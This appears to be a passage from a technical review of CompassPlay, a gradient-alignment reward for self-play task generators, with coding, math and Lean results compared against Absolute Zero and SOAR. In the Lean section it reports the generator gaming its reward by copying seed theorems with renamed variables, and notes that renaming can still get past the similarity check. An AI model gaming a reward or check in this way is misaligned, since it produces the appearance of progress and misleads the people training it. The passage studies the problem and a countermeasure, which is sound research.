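L_ref(θ) - L_ref(θ - ηg) ≈ η(g · g_ref).

The dot product g · g_ref multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds the products. The approximation is a first-order expansion, which treats the loss as linear and is accurate only for small steps. If the dot product is positive, training on the task should also help with the reference problems.

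A task can have a large dot product merely because its gradient is long. CompassPlay therefore divides by both lengths, which gives the cosine of the angle between the gradients:

reward = (g · g_ref) / (|g| × |g_ref|).

The reward is 1 if the gradients point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and -1 if they are opposite. For a model with only two weights and a reference gradient of (3, 4), four tasks with a pass rate of 0.5 might score as follows:

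| Task | Gradient | Length | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | (4, 3) | 5 | 24 | 0.96 |
| A partly relevant task with a long gradient | (30, 0) | 30 | 90 | 0.60 |
| The padded sum | (8, -6) | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| A task that teaches a harmful habit | (-3, 0) | 3 | -9 | -0.60 |

The dot product ranks the partly relevant task first, while the cosine ranks D first. In a test with one run of each, the cosine scored 2.3 points higher in coding and 3.0 higher in mathematics over the last quarter of training. The dot product led in mathematics until about step 160 of 200, so it would have looked better there in a shorter run. The test also used a different kind of gradient from the main method.

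The score describes one small step of imitating a correct solution, but the learner trains by reinforcement learning on its own attempts. Gradients that match reinforcement learning more closely gave worse results, and using them for both the task and the reference increased the compute for a run from 93 to 161 GPU-hours.

### Coding results, and the control without a generator reward

The main experiment uses Absolute Zero's code with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B as both generator and learner. The generated tasks are all about programs, but the reference gradient comes from 32 MATH problems with worked solutions, which the generator never sees. The team averaged each run's scores over steps 150 to 200, and the table's ranges are standard deviations across runs.

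| Version | Runs | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 46.63 | 40.54 |
| Only the learner's role trained | 1 | 55.01 | 48.03 |
| Absolute Zero's reward | 3 | 56.91 ± 0.72 | 47.72 ± 1.07 |
| CompassPlay | 3 | 58.41 ± 0.18 | 50.37 ± 2.87 |

CompassPlay beat Absolute Zero's reward by 1.5 points in coding and 2.7 in mathematics, and its average was higher on all eight benchmarks. The coding gain is about 3.5 times its standard error, but the mathematics gain is only 1.5 times, so with three runs per method there is a real chance that the mathematics gain is noise.

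Part of CompassPlay's lead also comes from extra computation. Its steps take about 37% longer because of the gradients, and a full run used 95 GPU-hours, compared with 71 for Absolute Zero's reward. The next table compares the two at equal compute.

| GPU-hours | Coding, Absolute Zero's reward | Coding, CompassPlay | Mathematics, Absolute Zero's reward | Mathematics, CompassPlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
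| 20 | 48.94 | 49.07 | 39.33 | 37.24 |
| 40 | 54.98 | 53.20 | 43.65 | 43.15 |
| 60 | 57.38 | 57.23 | 46.85 | 47.09 |
| 69 | 56.90 | 57.86 | 48.10 | 48.77 |

At 69 GPU-hours, close to the end of the runs that used less compute, CompassPlay leads by less than a point on each. Nobody ran Absolute Zero's reward for 95 GPU-hours, so it isn't clear how much of the final gap would remain.

In the control run, the model wrote its own tasks but trained only on its answers. It scored 0.3 points higher in mathematics than the average with Absolute Zero's reward, and 1.9 points lower in coding. At face value, these scores suggest that rewarding the generator for difficulty helped with coding, the kind of task the model practised, but not with mathematics.

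One run can't establish either result. If the control varies from run to run as much as Absolute Zero's reward does, the 95% interval for the difference extends about 5 points either side of the observed value in mathematics and 3.6 in coding, so both intervals include zero. The control also trained on about a third as many tokens, so the generator's reward wasn't the only difference. Zhao and colleagues found the opposite pattern in their own version of this test, on the general Qwen model, with nearly all of the gain in mathematics.

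CompassPlay's mathematics result also looks less secure against the control. It leads the control by 2.3 points, but most of that lead comes from AMC23, which has only 40 problems. On the other four mathematics benchmarks, the average lead is about 0.6 points.

The team also compared CompassPlay with SOAR. SOAR had no public code, so they wrote their own version. It used 109 GPU-hours for 20 rounds, which is more than ten times as much compute per step as CompassPlay. Each round needed 16 short training runs and produced at most four different rewards for 256 questions.

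This version of SOAR finished at 42.15 in coding and 33.16 in mathematics, below the untrained model on both. These scores are a poor guide to SOAR's quality because the team ran it once, for a tenth as many rounds as the original, and had to change the method in five ways. The team also trained a model that was already improving on coding tasks, whereas Sundaram and colleagues designed SOAR for a model that had stopped improving. The difference in cost is more dependable than these scores.

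### When the generator copies the reference

A second experiment used Lean and the 3,323 target theorems from Self-Guided Self-Play. It had no outside set of worked solutions, so the generator read a theorem that the learner had already proved, called the seed, and wrote a new theorem. The reference gradient came from the learner's proof of the seed.

The easiest way to match the seed's gradient is to copy the seed. A theorem with only its variables renamed has almost the same proof, so the cosine similarity between the two gradients is close to 1. By iteration 75, 96% of the eligible theorems were copies by the team's measure. In an audit of iteration 39, 77.5% were identical to their seeds apart from names and spacing. With a difficulty reward, copying fell below 1% by iteration 40.

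To measure copying, the team used Jaccard similarity, J, which divides the number of distinct words and symbols that two statements share by the number that appear in either. A theorem counted as a copy if J was above 0.8. To suppress copies, they multiplied the reward by a novelty factor:

reward = cosine × (1 - J).

A near copy with a cosine of 0.98 and a J of 0.95 now earns 0.049, while a new theorem with a cosine of only 0.3 and a J of 0.4 earns 0.18, so the generator earns more by writing something different. Copies stayed below 0.5% of eligible theorems from iteration 60 to 150. J compares the raw text, so renaming can still hide some similarity. At iteration 40, 1.5% of theorems were near copies by the raw measure, but 4.5% were near copies after the team standardised the names.

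Averaged over iterations 15 to 115, rewarding the generator only for novelty led to 7.9 fewer proved targets than rewarding it for difficulty. Using the cosine alone led to 3.1 more than the difficulty reward, and combining it with novelty led to 13.6 more. These differences are small relative to the 3,323 targets, and each method was run only once.

The combined reward reached the difficulty reward's final total in 93 iterations instead of 150, which saved 40% of the GPU-hours. But by iteration 150, the combined reward's total was 2,031, compared with 2,010 for the difficulty reward. Progress is slow late in such runs, so a lead of a few targets can look like a large time saving.

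Whether a generator copies depends on what it sees and which copies can earn reward. In early trials, Sundaram and colleagues found that a SOAR generator often copied sample questions, which is one reason their final prompt contains none. In Self-Guided Self-Play, an exact copy of the target would usually earn nothing because the learner hasn't proved the target yet. *GASP* also guides its generator with real problems that are hard for the learner. CompassPlay lacks this protection against copying because its seeds are theorems the learner can already prove.

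Using a proved seed also changes what the reward measures. A high cosine predicts a lower loss on a proof the learner has already found, and the formula has no term for the theorems the learner still can't prove.

### What a progress reward still needs

Both methods need reference problems, and the choice of problems determines which improvements earn a reward. SOAR uses hard problems with final answers. In coding, CompassPlay needs worked solutions, though only 32. Neither method measures other abilities, so a task that damages one still earns a reward if it improves the reference score. Final tests need separate problems, because a generator may improve the reference score in ways that don't carry over to other problems.

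CompassPlay still depends on the pass rate, because a task can earn the cosine reward only if the learner solves it on some of its eight attempts and fails on others. In coding, Python supplies the correct answer, so the program could calculate a gradient even for a task the learner has never solved. But reinforcement learning would have no successful attempt to learn from, and the predicted improvement wouldn't happen, so Task B still earns no reward.

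SOAR has no such rule, but it measures progress after only ten training steps. A task that prepares the learner for a later skill may show no gain by then. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) tries to account for delayed benefits by asking a language model which tasks are likely to help with others, and whether practising a rarely solved task is likely to lead to progress. It combines these judgements with measured learning progress to choose from a fixed set of goals in Craftax, a survival and crafting game. The combination improved learning, most clearly when the designer cared about a single target goal. However, the language model made its judgements in advance, and they covered only helpful effects, so a task did not get lower priority for making the learner worse at something else.
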